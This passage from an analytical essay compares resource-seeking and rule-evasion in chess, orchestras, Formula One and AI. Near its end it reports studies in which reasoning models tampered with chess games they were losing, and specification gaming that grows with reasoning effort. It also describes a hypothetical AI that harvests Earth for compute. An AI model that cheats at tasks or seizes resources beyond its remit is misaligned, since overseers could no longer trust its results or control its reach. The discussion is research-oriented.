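Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, presented a form of chess in 1996 that he wanted to depend on what players could work out at the board, not on openings they had memorised. The pawns start in their usual places, but a random draw decides the order of the pieces behind them, which is the same for both sides. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then six squares for the queen and ten ways to place the knights, which leaves only one arrangement for the king and rooks. This gives 960 starting positions, so the game is called Chess960.

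A team with 3,000 hours to prepare for ordinary chess can spend them all on its one starting position. In Chess960, the team would have about three hours for each of the 960 starting positions, and the player would have to remember the results for all of them. The organisers draw the position shortly before play, so most of this work would be wasted.

Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner now promote the game as Freestyle chess. In their 2025 series, Vincent Keymer won in Weissenhaus, Carlsen in Paris and Levon Aronian in Las Vegas. That year the organisers quarrelled with FIDE over the right to award a world championship title, but the two sides then launched a joint championship in Weissenhaus on 13 February 2026. Eight players competed for $300,000, including $100,000 for the winner, according to FIDE (2026). Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final, winning the decisive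 third game from a lost position (FIDE, 2026). Keymer later won an open tournament in Karlsruhe on tiebreak, which earned him €60,000 and a place in the 2027 championship, according to FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open*.

FIDE calls the 2026 event the first official Freestyle championship, but *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2026* counts it as the third official championship in Chess960, after those of 2019 and 2022.

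Shuffling the starting position removes most of the value of a player's file of opening analysis, and of the seconds' work in producing it. A secret move prepared for move 15 is worth very little if the position will probably never arise. But the shuffle doesn't affect the rest of a player's preparation, such as studying endgames, practising calculation, keeping fit and looking for weaknesses in an opponent's style. Players can also play training games from random starting positions and check them with an engine, to learn how to handle unprotected pawns or an awkwardly placed king. A player who values thinking at the board might even prefer this training to memorising engine moves.

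It is hard to say how much total preparation falls. In the Tullock contest, spending rises in proportion to the prize. The winner's prize in Weissenhaus was $100,000, half of what a single win pays in Geneva. If players prepare less for Freestyle events, the smaller prizes may be part of the reason. Larger prizes could bring back long training camps, though players would do different work in them.

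The shuffle also creates a new secret, the starting position. A player who learned the Freestyle position a day before the opponent could study it with an engine. Secret engine help during the game also becomes more tempting, because neither player can rely on remembered moves. Organisers therefore have to protect the draw from leaks as well as watch the players.

### The same machines for every engine

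In games between chess engines, a developer with a faster computer has an advantage. The rules of the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship, as quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, did not restrict hardware. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) instead runs engines on machines that the organisers provide.

Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) describes the equipment, which a sponsor donated. Traditional engines run on two processors with a total of 256 cores, up from 52. Engines that rely on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, mostly need graphics cards. They now have eight new cards with about 174,000 small cores in total, up from two cards with 13,824.

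These figures show why it is hard to give different kinds of program equal machines. The number of cores rose almost fivefold for traditional engines and nearly thirteenfold for those that use graphics cards. The cores differ in design, so this doesn't prove that the new equipment favoured the second group, but there is no neutral way to compare the two kinds of hardware. John Kominek explains in *What hardware is used for chess engine games ?* that both kinds of engine had shared one machine since Season 23, after years on separate ones. Season 28 returned to two separate machines.

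When all programs run on the same hardware, a developer gains nothing at the tournament from owning a fast computer, so the effort goes into improving the program beforehand. The TCEC rules, as quoted by Kappe in *Will TCEC need to rewrite their rules?*, list three parts of a neural-network engine: the code for training the network, the network itself, and the program that runs it. Only the last two play in the tournament. During preparation, developers can train the network on whatever computers they have, so those with more computing power can still gain an advantage.

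Development hasn't slowed. According to Chessdom, the average rating of the top ten engines rose by 60 points in less than a year, after taking three years to rise by the previous 60. Engine ratings come from games between engines, so they aren't comparable with human ratings. The favourite, Stockfish, was rated 3728 and its nearest rival 3693, so Stockfish would be expected to score 55% against it. Gabriele Lombardo, who was not yet 18, wrote the fourth-highest rated engine, Obsidian. A young programmer would have had little chance of buying 256 processor cores, so the rule probably makes the competition more open, though free access to other people's code also helps.

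That access tempts developers to copy somebody else's network, which saves the cost of training one and is harder to notice than an extra computer. The rules that Kappe quotes include a section on uniqueness, but Kappe called the rules for neural networks somewhat arbitrary and vague. Birchfield's *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training* makes a more basic complaint about a later event. Developers also have a reason to lobby the organisers for hardware that suits their own program.

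A program whose only goal was to play good moves would benefit if the organisers bought the fastest machine possible, but would gain little from every engine using the same one.

### Auditions behind a screen

Until the 1970s, the music directors of the leading American orchestras largely chose the players themselves, often from among the students of a few teachers. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes how orchestras then began to advertise their vacancies, so that a position that once drew fewer than 20 candidates could now draw more than 100. Most orchestras also put up a screen between the candidate and the jury. Some rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps, or asked women to take off their shoes while the personnel manager made the sound of footsteps for them. Candidates were identified by number and usually played for five to ten minutes, mostly from music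 that the orchestra had told them in advance.

The audition screen is unusual among these rules because it makes judges focus more on the performance. A candidate's sex, looks, famous teacher or well-known name should not affect the result. The screen also hides the violin, so a Stradivari can help only through its sound or the confidence it gives the player. But judges can still hear what a candidate learned from the famous teacher and from hours of practice. A candidate who can no longer rely on a recommendation has more reason to spend time and money on lessons and practice.

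The incentive is strong because the jobs are good. Goldin and Rouse report that in 1995 the Boston Symphony paid at least $1,400 a week year-round, and that orchestras normally granted tenure for life after a short trial period. A candidate who knows the set passages can spend months perfecting ten minutes of music, which does not necessarily improve their playing in a two-hour concert.

Candidates can still use their reputation to get around the screen. Orchestras often ask for a résumé and a recording first, and some reject candidates based on these. A dishonest candidate could have an edited recording made. Musicians already known to be good enough may go straight to a later round, and the last round usually has no screen. In the records of eight orchestras that Goldin and Rouse studied, 84% of preliminary rounds were blind but only 17% of finals. Some jurors may also try to guess who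 is playing, though the musicians and managers interviewed said these guesses were usually wrong.

The study is best known for its findings about women. In the raw data, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that blind auditions attracted more women, including some who were less qualified, so they also looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen.

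| Women who auditioned both ways | Success without a screen | Success with a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, where no semifinal followed | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Final round | 8.7% | 23.5% |
| Hired, over the whole audition | 1.7% | 2.7% |

In semifinals, the screen appeared to have the opposite effect. Goldin and Rouse acknowledge this and say that some of their estimates have large standard errors, so chance could have changed them a good deal. They still conclude that the evidence on balance favours an effect, and estimate that the screen can explain about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires.

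Critics later attacked the widely repeated claim that blind auditions had raised women's chances by 50%. The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the figure came from, according to The Japan Times (2019). Hot Air (2019) reports that he later found its source, but objected to stating the figure in a conclusion without its standard error, which was large. Reason called the findings significantly overstated.

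The criticism of the precise figure is fair. In a simple comparison, a difference between 1.7% and 2.7% would need about 1,700 auditions by women with a screen, and as many without, to reach two standard errors. Only 28 of the final rounds in the records were blind, with about five candidates in each. But The Japan Times is also right that noisy data don't prove the screen had no effect. A jury behind a screen can't choose somebody for their appearance, though it is uncertain how often juries used to do so.

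### A limit on total spending: Formula One

Formula One motor racing is less like a recital than chess is, because it judges competitors by who finishes first. But it has tried a remedy that follows from the Tullock contest. In 2021 the FIA, the sport's governing body, limited how much each team could spend. Until then, richer teams could outspend the others on staff, technology and buildings.

Formula 1's cost cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, with an allowance for inflation, according to Barretto (2026) in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*. It rose to $215 million in 2026, but Barretto describes this as roughly neutral because the cap now covers more. For example, teams must now count the yearly depreciation of their equipment, where they previously had a separate allowance of $36 million over four years.

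The cap covers the design, manufacture and testing of the car. It excludes marketing, the drivers' pay, and the pay of the three most expensive other employees. The FIA's *Section D* (2026) also excludes property costs and, up to a limit, staff bonuses. A team that has reached the cap can therefore still spend freely on a better driver or a star engineer. Within the cap, it has to get more speed from each dollar, which makes efficient engineers more valuable and expensive ones less so. According to The Race's *How FIA’s trying to close an F1 team ‘side project’ loophole*, Christian Horner, then Red Bull's team principal, said he let the senior engineer Rob Marshall leave for McLaren partly because Marshall's salary would have been hard to justify when cheaper engineers could do the job.

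The Tullock contest helps explain why such a limit needs policing. With a prize of $200,000 and no limit, the last dollar each player spends adds one dollar to their expected prize money. With a limit of $20,000, the first dollar above it would add $2.50. Players therefore gain more from secretly breaking the limit when it is tighter.

Teams soon found legal ways around the Formula One cap. Several had sister companies that did engineering for other customers and could develop technology, then pass it to the racing team for little or nothing. In 2023 the FIA ruled that teams must count the real value of anything they received this way. Teams also moved staff to part-time work on the cars, so that only part of their pay counted. *F1 moves to close budget cap loopholes* (2024) reports that, according to one team boss, the top teams had grown to 1,500 people, although people had expected the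 cap to make them smaller. Since 2026, teams have generally had to count the whole cost of anyone who spends any time on their cars, though the FIA still allows exceptions for some shared work, such as supplying engines.

The breaches found so far have been small:

| Season | Team | What the FIA found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Red Bull | Overspent by £1,864,000, or 1.6% | $7 million and 10% less aerodynamic testing for a year |
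| 2024 | Aston Martin | Procedural breach, below the cap | Settlement with the FIA |
| 2025 | Williams | Overspent by £627,000, or 0.48% | A fine and 1.5% less aerodynamic testing for a year |
| 2025 | Alpine | Procedural breach, below the cap | A fine |

Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* lists 13 errors in Red Bull's accounts, in areas such as catering, bonuses, travel and spare parts. With the correct treatment of a tax credit, the overspend would have been only 0.37%. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith. Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* attributes Williams' extra costs to changes to the company's structure and reports that the FIA found no evidence that the team had gained or sought any advantage. In its findings for 2024, the FIA described Aston Martin's breach as very minor and outside the team's control.

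The record suggests that most teams take the cap seriously, though it doesn't include any breaches the FIA has missed. Checking the 2025 accounts of 11 teams and five engine manufacturers took eight months. Red Bull's fine was about three times its overspend, but under the current rules fines don't count towards the cap, so a rich team could pay one without giving up any work on the car. A cut in testing, however, directly reduces a team's preparation.

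Nobody has shown that the cap made the racing closer. The FIA found that all ten teams kept to the cap in 2022, yet Red Bull won every race early in the 2023 season (Front Office Sports, *F1’s Cost Cap Controversy Under Control, Red Bull Still Dominating*). A limit on yearly spending doesn't take away the buildings and knowledge that a team bought earlier. *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance* (Foghsgaard and Nymand, 2024) compared races from 1998 to 2023 and found no evidence that the cap had made the sport more balanced. However, new technical rules introduced in 2022 make the cap's effect hard to isolate.

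Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, measured how much the order of the drivers changed between the start and finish of each race from 1950 to 2024. It changed less in the last two decades than ever before. They found lasting shifts in the trend around 1965, 1981 and 1992, but none when the cost cap began. Their main test could not have detected one then, because it only considered periods of at least about 11 seasons. A version that allowed shorter periods didn't detect one either, but the data include only four seasons under the cap, which is very little evidence.

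### Would an agent that only wants to perform well obey?

Suits' golfers and chess players keep to the rules because otherwise they would not be playing the game. This reason may not extend to limits on preparation. A driver can take a corner perfectly in a car that cost £2 million more than the sport's spending cap allows. An agent whose standard covers only the driving would obey the cap for fear that the FIA would exclude it from racing, but would not object to a breach that nobody could discover. An agent that regarded the cap as part of the sport would object even to a hidden breach, because it would not count a win in that car as a win at the sport.

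In freestyle chess, players may memorise opening moves for all 960 starting positions, but they have little reason to try because the work would hardly improve their play. Organisers can remove an incentive this way only where they can change the task itself. In a music audition, they could draw the pieces at random on the day, but a violinist who had practised for another thousand hours would still probably play them better.

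## Who acquires the resources in chess and music, the performer or the institution?

Federations and orchestras restrict how performers prepare, but they also pay for some of that preparation. This suggests another defense of the hope that an agent devoted to performing well would have little reason to gather resources. Perhaps institutions can gather the money, instruments and computers while performers concentrate on performing.

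### MacIntyre's division of labour

MacIntyre describes roughly this arrangement in *After Virtue*. A practice such as chess offers internal goods, but he thinks no practice lasts long without a supporting institution. He argues that institutions have to deal in external goods to sustain themselves and the practices that depend on them. They acquire money and materials, rank people by power and status, and hand out all of these as rewards.

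Moore (2002), in *On the Implications of the Practice–Institution Distinction*, uses a chess club to illustrate the difference between a practice and an institution. Serious players need a club, and the club needs a committee, rules, membership fees and somebody to decide who plays in which team. The club also wins or loses trophies, gains a reputation and has to stay solvent. Although none of this is part of playing chess, there would be much less good chess without it.

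MacIntyre worries that institutions can corrupt the practices they sustain. He thinks the two are so closely connected that an institution's acquisitiveness and competitiveness always threaten the practice's ideals. In Moore's example, the club's committee raises the fee to attract a "better" class of member and climb several leagues, at the expense of ordinary players who want to enjoy the game and improve as far as they can. The decision might improve the best chess played at the club, by giving its best players stronger opponents, while driving other members away.

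The division of labour is also not strict, because performers usually know best what is worth acquiring. Sinnicks stresses that judging a practice's internal goods requires experience of that practice, so a fundraiser who doesn't play chess has to ask whether a grandmaster needs a faster computer or a better coach. Moore also gives performers the first responsibility for resisting the institution when it becomes too focused on external goods, which he thinks will inevitably happen at times.

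### Are external goods bad, or only bad in excess?

Philosophers disagree about how MacIntyre regards the money and power that institutions pursue. Their dispute goes back to a disagreement between Plato and Aristotle. Plato often wrote that wealth and reputation only seem to be goods and that people should avoid pursuing them. Aristotle thought a happy life requires some of both, and that the harm comes from excess.

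MacIntyre's writing supports both readings. He insists that external goods really are goods and that nobody can despise them altogether without some hypocrisy. But he also writes of "the corrupting power of institutions", as if every institution corrupted its practice. On the reading closer to Plato, a virtuous manager is a contradiction in terms. Readers who side with Aristotle reply that all institutions pursue money but only some are corrupt, so the pursuit of money can't by itself be the cause. They cite the fair-trade company Traidcraft as a virtuous business. Others think MacIntyre's real target is capitalism. Beadle (2008), in *Why Business Cannot Be a Practice*, stresses MacIntyre's complaint that capitalism rewards people unjustly and teaches them to want more than they deserve.

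The reading closer to Aristotle fits MacIntyre's argument better. If pursuing money were always a corruption, every practice would depend on something people ought to avoid. Sinnicks likewise holds that people can seek and use external goods virtuously.

Moderation is hard to define for an institution that supports a performer. Aristotle's example is the body, which needs food and can have enough of it. A chess team never has enough in this sense, because a faster computer will nearly always help a little. An official who acquires only what is useful for good chess may therefore acquire a great deal without being greedy.

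### A supercomputer for Ian Nepomniachtchi

In April 2021, the Russian grandmaster Ian Nepomniachtchi won the Candidates Tournament, which decides who will challenge the world chess champion. Skoltech, a research university near Moscow, then announced that its supercomputer, Zhores, had helped him prepare (Skoltech, 2021).

Nepomniachtchi's team approached Skoltech's researchers for help several months before the tournament, and together they adapted several existing chess engines to run on the machine. The team could use it around the clock. Nepomniachtchi thanked Skoltech for "the full range of computational power" and the systems architect Yuri Shkandybin for setting it up. Skoltech's announcement doesn't mention a price or who paid.

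Zhores helped the team evaluate tens of millions of positions per second. A powerful desktop computer running Stockfish can evaluate about as many, so this speed alone doesn't mean Nepomniachtchi had a large advantage. But a cluster can analyse many openings at once and is more useful for engines that rely on neural networks. Shkandybin said that every top player had a lot of computing power available.

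Arkady Dvorkovich's position was awkward because he was both president of FIDE, which organises the Candidates, and chairman of the Skolkovo Foundation, which manages the innovation centre where Skoltech is based. The announcement gives both titles and quotes him saying that "our computational resources" had played a "small but significant part" in the victory.

Peter Heine Nielsen, one of Anand's seconds in 2010, objected before the 2022 Candidates, writing that anyone in FIDE's leadership who was helping a player "this time" should declare it, according to Chessdom's *Nepo used a super-computer to prepare for Candidates?!*. Dvorkovich had decided in March 2022 to give up the foundation's chairmanship. Chessdom also says, citing news from April 2021, that the supercomputer was used to prepare Nepomniachtchi for his 2021 title match against Carlsen. Skoltech reported that April only that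 the team hoped to continue working together for the match.

Nielsen was not a neutral critic. He had helped Carlsen prepare for title matches, and by July 2022 he was campaigning for FIDE deputy president on a ticket opposed to Dvorkovich, as Doggers reports in *Fighting Russian Influence, Baryshpolets, Nielsen Aim To Topple Dvorkovich*. But his interest in the matter predated the campaign. In Lichess' *FIDE*, an interview from the year after Dvorkovich took office, Nielsen said the new leadership was surprisingly lacking in transparency.

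His demand was reasonable whatever his motives, and even if Dvorkovich didn't arrange the computer time. Nothing in Skoltech's account suggests that he did. But a federation president may have to settle disputes between players, so the others have good reason to know if an organisation he chairs is connected with helping one of them. A declaration would also have been easy to make. Skoltech announced its help only after the tournament, too late for Nepomniachtchi's rivals to do anything about it.

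Nepomniachtchi's team identified the resource it needed and went to get it rather than leaving that to an institution, much as Topalov and his manager had decided to use Bulgaria's supercomputer. Supporters can also suggest resources a player may not have considered. Sergey Rykovanov, who led Skoltech's high-performance computing group, said it might become possible to train a neural network to imitate a particular player's style. A player could then practise against an imitation of the next opponent.

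### Families, sponsors and the Soviet state

Gukesh's father, a surgeon, cut back his work to travel with him to tournaments, and family friends helped with the costs. In 2020, when Gukesh was 14, Anand and the investment firm WestBridge Capital founded the WestBridge Anand Chess Academy, which supports a small group of talented young Indians. Its members, who included Gukesh and Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa, got access to Anand and other strong trainers. Anand later helped Gukesh prepare for the 2024 title match.

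Nielsen's principle applies here too, because Anand was FIDE's deputy president at the time. Dvorkovich, in *Statement by FIDE President Arkady Dvorkovich*, called the European Union's sanctions against him unlawful but suspended his powers in July 2026, and Anand became interim president. Delegates have since elected Timur Turlov as president and Anand as deputy president, according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026). Such overlaps are hard to avoid. If only experienced players can judge what chess needs, federations will want former champions in charge, and former champions often have pupils.

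The Adani Group sponsors Praggnanandhaa, who in June 2026 became the first Indian to win the Norway Chess tournament. In IANS's *Grateful for the support, it's essential to succeed* (2026), he thanked Adani and said strong corporate support was important in helping athletes perform at the highest level. A sponsored player has an obvious reason to say this, but Business Standard's *Funding stalemate in Indian chess* (2026) also describes steep costs and limited money for rising players, which the large rewards at the top tend to hide.

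This pattern suggests how an institution can distort a practice without anyone behaving badly. A company that sponsors chess for publicity will prefer famous players who already win. But if extra practice helps less experienced players most, as the Argentine ratings suggest, paying for their practice time would do more for the quality of chess.

The Soviet Union supported chess on a far larger scale. From the 1920s, the state paid for clubs, trainers and tournaments, and later gave leading players regular stipends. Every world champion from 1948 until Bobby Fischer's victory in 1972 was Soviet. Some of this success probably came from the game's popularity in a large country, but state money helped make it popular.

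Even under this system, players asked for support. In his memoirs, Mikhail Botvinnik recalled writing to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, in 1939 for help arranging a title match against Alexander Alekhine. Molotov, whose government wanted a Soviet champion, telegraphed his approval, but the war prevented the match.

The state could also withdraw its support. Mark Taimanov, a grandmaster who was also a concert pianist, lost 6–0 to Fischer in 1971. Soviet officials suspected a political motive, stopped his stipend and barred him from travelling abroad. They relented only after Fischer had beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen by the same score. Taimanov had played badly by his own standards, but officials punished him for the damage to Soviet prestige. This is close to what MacIntyre means by corruption, because prestige, an external good, had replaced the quality of the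 chess as the reason for supporting a player.

| Case | Who asked or took the first step | Who supplied the resources | What the supplier could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botvinnik, 1939 | Botvinnik | The Soviet government | A Soviet world champion |
| Topalov, 2010 | Topalov and his manager | The Bulgarian state, with IBM | Publicity for the machine |
| Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | His team | Skoltech | Publicity for its researchers |
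| Gukesh, from 2020 | Anand and WestBridge | WestBridge | Reputation |

In three of these four cases, the player's side asked for the resources, as did Beethoven, who drafted the terms of his own annuity. The four cases are not a random sample, and people remember successful requests better than refusals. Still, the cases suggest that a devoted performer can have a part in acquiring resources.

### Grietzer's support practices

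Grietzer's term "support practice" covers more of a performer's possible supporters than institutions alone. In The Gradient, he includes raising money, maintaining a suitable environment, coaching or treating participants, developing technology for them, and explaining the practice to the public. He thinks each has its own role morality, or set of duties towards the practice it supports. For example, a good couples' therapist is closely involved in a relationship without being part of it, and would overstep by deciding for the couple what their marriage should be like.

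Such duties may prevent a supporter from taking over the practice, but they don't protect people outside it. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that treats its clients well but harvests Earth for computing power to become an even better therapist for them. The couple might have no complaint about their therapy, but everyone on Earth would be harmed.

One could try to solve this by making the AI a supporter of all human flourishing, so that nobody is outside its care. Grietzer doubts that this is a natural role. He thinks we don't grasp human flourishing directly as a single practice, but only as many practices that fit together and help one another. He would therefore have every supporter follow virtues that apply to whatever it does, working "carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly, sensitively".

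Grietzer also thinks a supporter with these virtues can be good at its job. Even if the most effective engineering managers are ruthless, a nice manager can become more effective without becoming less nice, because there are many nice techniques left to master. He treats this as a condition for training an AI successfully. But the nice manager may fall behind a ruthless rival, which would matter to a chess team or an orchestra competing for donors.

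MacIntyre's view of teaching challenges the idea that supporters have standards of their own. In an interview that Beadle quotes, MacIntyre denies that teaching is a practice, because it is "never more than a means". A mathematics teacher pursues the goods of mathematics and a music teacher those of music. If the same is true of chess seconds and fundraisers, their only standard is that of the activity they support, and by that standard another computer is usually an improvement. Moore does count teaching as a practice. But even if he is right, being an excellent teacher means doing things like explaining clearly, and this sets no limit on how many classrooms or computers to acquire.

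### Can honesty and kindness restrain a supporter?

Grietzer's virtues are easy to apply to the therapist on Mars, since taking over a planet full of people is plainly unkind. Zhores is a better test of how they apply to ordinary cases. No one has shown that anybody at Skoltech stole anything or lied, and helping a player who asks is kind. The problem was that a man with duties to every player also chaired an organisation connected with the help for one of them. Of the seven words on Grietzer's list, "accountably" is the most relevant, but a person can't work out from good character alone exactly what to declare, to whom and by when, so FIDE would need a rule.

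The virtues also don't settle how much each supporter should get. Suppose a mathematician, a chess team and a hospital all want the same computing cluster for the same month. Three kind and honest supporters could each make a sincere case for having all of it. Grietzer acknowledges that supporters must share out scarce resources and treats this as part of the fundamental question for AI alignment, but again answers with the list of virtues. The virtues would improve the discussion, because the supporters would tell the truth about their needs and listen to one another, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the cluster.

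Kindness can even increase how much a supporter seeks. A fundraiser who cares about every young violinist in the country, rather than just one, wants thousands of good violins. The virtues therefore restrain how a supporter acquires resources more than how much it tries to acquire.

Rules, by contrast, can be evaded. Grietzer notes a common suspicion that an advanced AI would find ways around prohibitions such as "never lie", and Formula One teams found legal ways around a spending cap within a few years. The two kinds of restraint therefore work best together. An honest supporter is less likely to look for loopholes and can use a rule on declarations to work out what to disclose. Sinnicks makes a related case for regulation in workplaces. He thinks general rules are better suited to removing serious threats than to prescribing how people should pursue excellence, because outsiders can't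 judge the internal goods of each practice.

### What changes when someone else does the acquiring

When a supporter acquires the resources, the total sought and the people responsible change more than the performer's motives do. A pianist who cares about next year's concerts has the same reason to want a better piano whether the pianist or a foundation buys it. If a foundation buys it, the pianist benefits because they can spend less time thinking about money. St Augustine complained that running a monastery distracted him from his spiritual life, and many musicians who organise their own concerts could make a similar complaint.

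But this benefit also removes a limit on acquisition. In the ten-season example, a performer working alone gained at most two extra units of input, because acquiring each one took a season away from performing. If a supporter gathers one unit per season while the performer performs in all ten, the performer has one unit in the first season and ten in the last. The total quality is 798 instead of 600, and the pair has acquired nine extra units instead of one or two. The ninth improves only the last performance, from 90 to 90.9, but a supporter with no better use of the time would still acquire it.

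Sharing through an institution can also reduce the total resources acquired. Ten chess players who each need a powerful computer for a tenth of the year can manage with one if they belong to the same academy, provided they don't all need it before the same tournament. Rivals for a title, however, will rarely share a computer that holds their secret openings. In music, an orchestra's library saves each player from buying every score. An institution's effect on the total therefore depends partly on whether it serves many performers with similar needs or puts all its effort into one.

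Institutions also acquire resources for themselves. Their officials have salaries and careers, and may keep raising money after the performers have all they can use. A performer who loves only playing has no such motive, so this part of the resource-seeking comes from the institution.

The division between performer and institution can also weaken a performer's scruples. Grietzer's decision rule, which gives most weight to the quality of the agent's present act, would stop an honest performer from stealing a computer. But asking a supporter for more computing power seems innocent. If the supporter then steals a computer, the performer has stolen nothing and may never learn where it came from. A standard meant to restrain the performer would also have to cover what the performer requests, accepts and deliberately avoids asking about.

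An institution, on the other hand, can refuse a request. When a performer has to ask for a supercomputer, as Nepomniachtchi's team did, somebody else can consider what other people would lose. This is a useful safeguard if the person deciding has duties to those people and little to gain from the performer's success. It is much weaker if the institution shares the credit, as Skoltech did and as an AI developer may when its model does well. The power to refuse can also be abused, as when officials withdrew Taimanov's stipend over a single match.

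## Who acquires the computing power in AI, the model or its developer?

A chess program depends on computing power even more than a grandmaster depends on seconds, the assistants who help with preparation, but it has never had to acquire that power itself. Companies and volunteers choose, pay for and switch on the machines. People supply computing power to today's general AI models in much the same way, but some of these models can also act on the computers around them.

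### Who supplied Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Stockfish?

IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match 4–2 to Kasparov, then world champion, in February 1996. IBM's team prepared for the rematch much as a human challenger's team would. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the team improved the endgame databases and the way the program evaluated positions, hired more grandmasters as advisers, and developed ways to disguise the computer's strategy. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. It had 32 processors and hundreds of chips designed for chess, and it examined 200 million positions a second, compared with 1,100 a second for the first program to play regular chess credibly, in 1962.

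AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used most of its computing power during training, before its matches. It started with only the rules, played tens of millions of games against itself, and learned from the results which moves were promising. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate those games, and training took about nine hours. In matches, AlphaZero ran on four such chips and examined about 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue, but it was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

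Leela Chess Zero, an open project that began in 2018, copied AlphaZero's method without a large company to pay for it. Volunteers generate the training games on their own computers. Stockfish also relies on volunteers, mostly to test whether a proposed change makes the program stronger. By 2023, its testing system could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the announcement of Stockfish 16. Topalov's cluster had 112 processor cores. When the Stockfish team announced Stockfish 19 in 2026, it was still asking people to donate hours or days of processor time.

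Stockfish and Leela compete in engine tournaments, but the two projects share what they learn. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, its networks were trained on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, so people who lent computers to Leela also strengthened its main rival. Topalov's team, by contrast, paid to keep Rybka 4 from his opponent. The volunteers may enjoy seeing their own program win, but their projects behave more like an agent that wants good chess than one that wants a title.

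None of these programs sought any of this help. They could choose only their moves and how long to think about each one. People acquired the extra computing power because it would improve the programs' play.

### How much strength does extra computing power add?

The Stockfish project has tested this by playing the program against itself. Its results page, *Useful data*, includes 2,161 games in which each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. One copy ran eight threads, or parallel streams of calculation, and the other ran one. The copy with eight threads won 1,606 games, drew 540 and lost 15, an advantage of 327 rating points.

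A single thread with eight times as long to think did about 66 points better still, because threads searching in parallel waste some of their computation. So a program's strength depends on how it gets extra computing power as well as how much it gets.

The gain falls as the program has more time. In the ten-second games, making the computer 1% faster adds about 2.1 points. In games six times as long, it adds about 1.4. Against an equal opponent, 2.1 points raise the expected score from 50% to 50.3%, which no human player would ever notice. The project's developers do care about such gains. A change that makes the program 1% faster has nearly an 85% chance of passing their test in the longer games. (Matches between two copies of one program tend to exaggerate what the same improvement would gain against other opponents.)

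Better software has also made chess programs much stronger. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on the same type of desktop processor. Stockfish's rating rose by 348 to 521 points between November 2016 and January 2026, depending on which of the index's three lists is used. The largest step came in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. Stockfish 19 has since added up to 44 points, roughly what a computer 20% to 40% faster would add in the project's own tests. Programs of only 4,096 bytes now have ratings above 3100, according to Chessdom.

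Users get these gains for free and without a new computer. But producing them took computing power, because volunteers' machines tested the changes and Leela's network evaluated the training positions.

### Why AI developers buy so much of it

General AI models also use computing power both in training and when they answer a question. Google DeepMind (2026) measured the effect of computing power used in answering for Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that reasons at length. Its scores on Olympiad-level mathematics problems rose steadily as it used more computing power, reaching about 90% for the January 2026 version. The scale for computing power was logarithmic, so each further gain in the score required multiplying the amount used. The January version also did better than the July 2025 version with the same computing power. As in chess, a developer can improve performance by buying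 more computing power or by building a better program, and usually tries to do both.

Alphabet, which owns Google, planned to spend $175–185 billion on capital investment in 2026, about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026). FutureSearch (2026) later put the figure at about $205 billion. This money also pays for data centres that serve Google's other businesses, so it does not measure what one model needs.

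Some of the spending is based on what future models are expected to do. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI automatically creates better versions of itself, a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry (Efrati, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*).

In October 2026, Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

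The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave self-improvement more credit in a November interview with the Financial Times. He called it a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, which had reached four models in five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts conflict somewhat, though AI could help a great deal with particular stages without yet speeding up the whole process. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process ran without people.

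Google had a reason to buy computing power that didn't depend on Gemini's goals. Suppose a developer trained a model whose goals concerned only its current answer, not its later performances. More computing power would still raise the model's scores and attract more customers, so the developer would still buy it. Developers also want profits and prestige and have to keep up with one another, and training a model that doesn't seek resources doesn't reduce these motives.

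### Cheating at chess

In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had general models play chess against Stockfish. Unlike a chess program, the models could do more than choose moves. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing it. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

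Tampering is outcome-judged behaviour, like that of MacIntyre's child who plays for candy, because it doesn't improve any of the model's moves. The models also didn't need more computing power to do it. The study is good evidence that a model can cheat when it can't win by playing, but it provides little evidence about whether a model will seek better inputs.

Newer models still engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying a task's stated measure in a way its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from all the frontier AI companies. Training that rewards successful reasoning increased it substantially, and models did it more often when they put more effort into reasoning.

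Extra computing power, used as thinking time, makes Stockfish play better chess, but in that last result it also made models more likely to cheat. A developer who counts only completed tasks might see this as an improvement, but someone who judges how a model does the work would have to count the cheating against it, and might prefer to give it less time.

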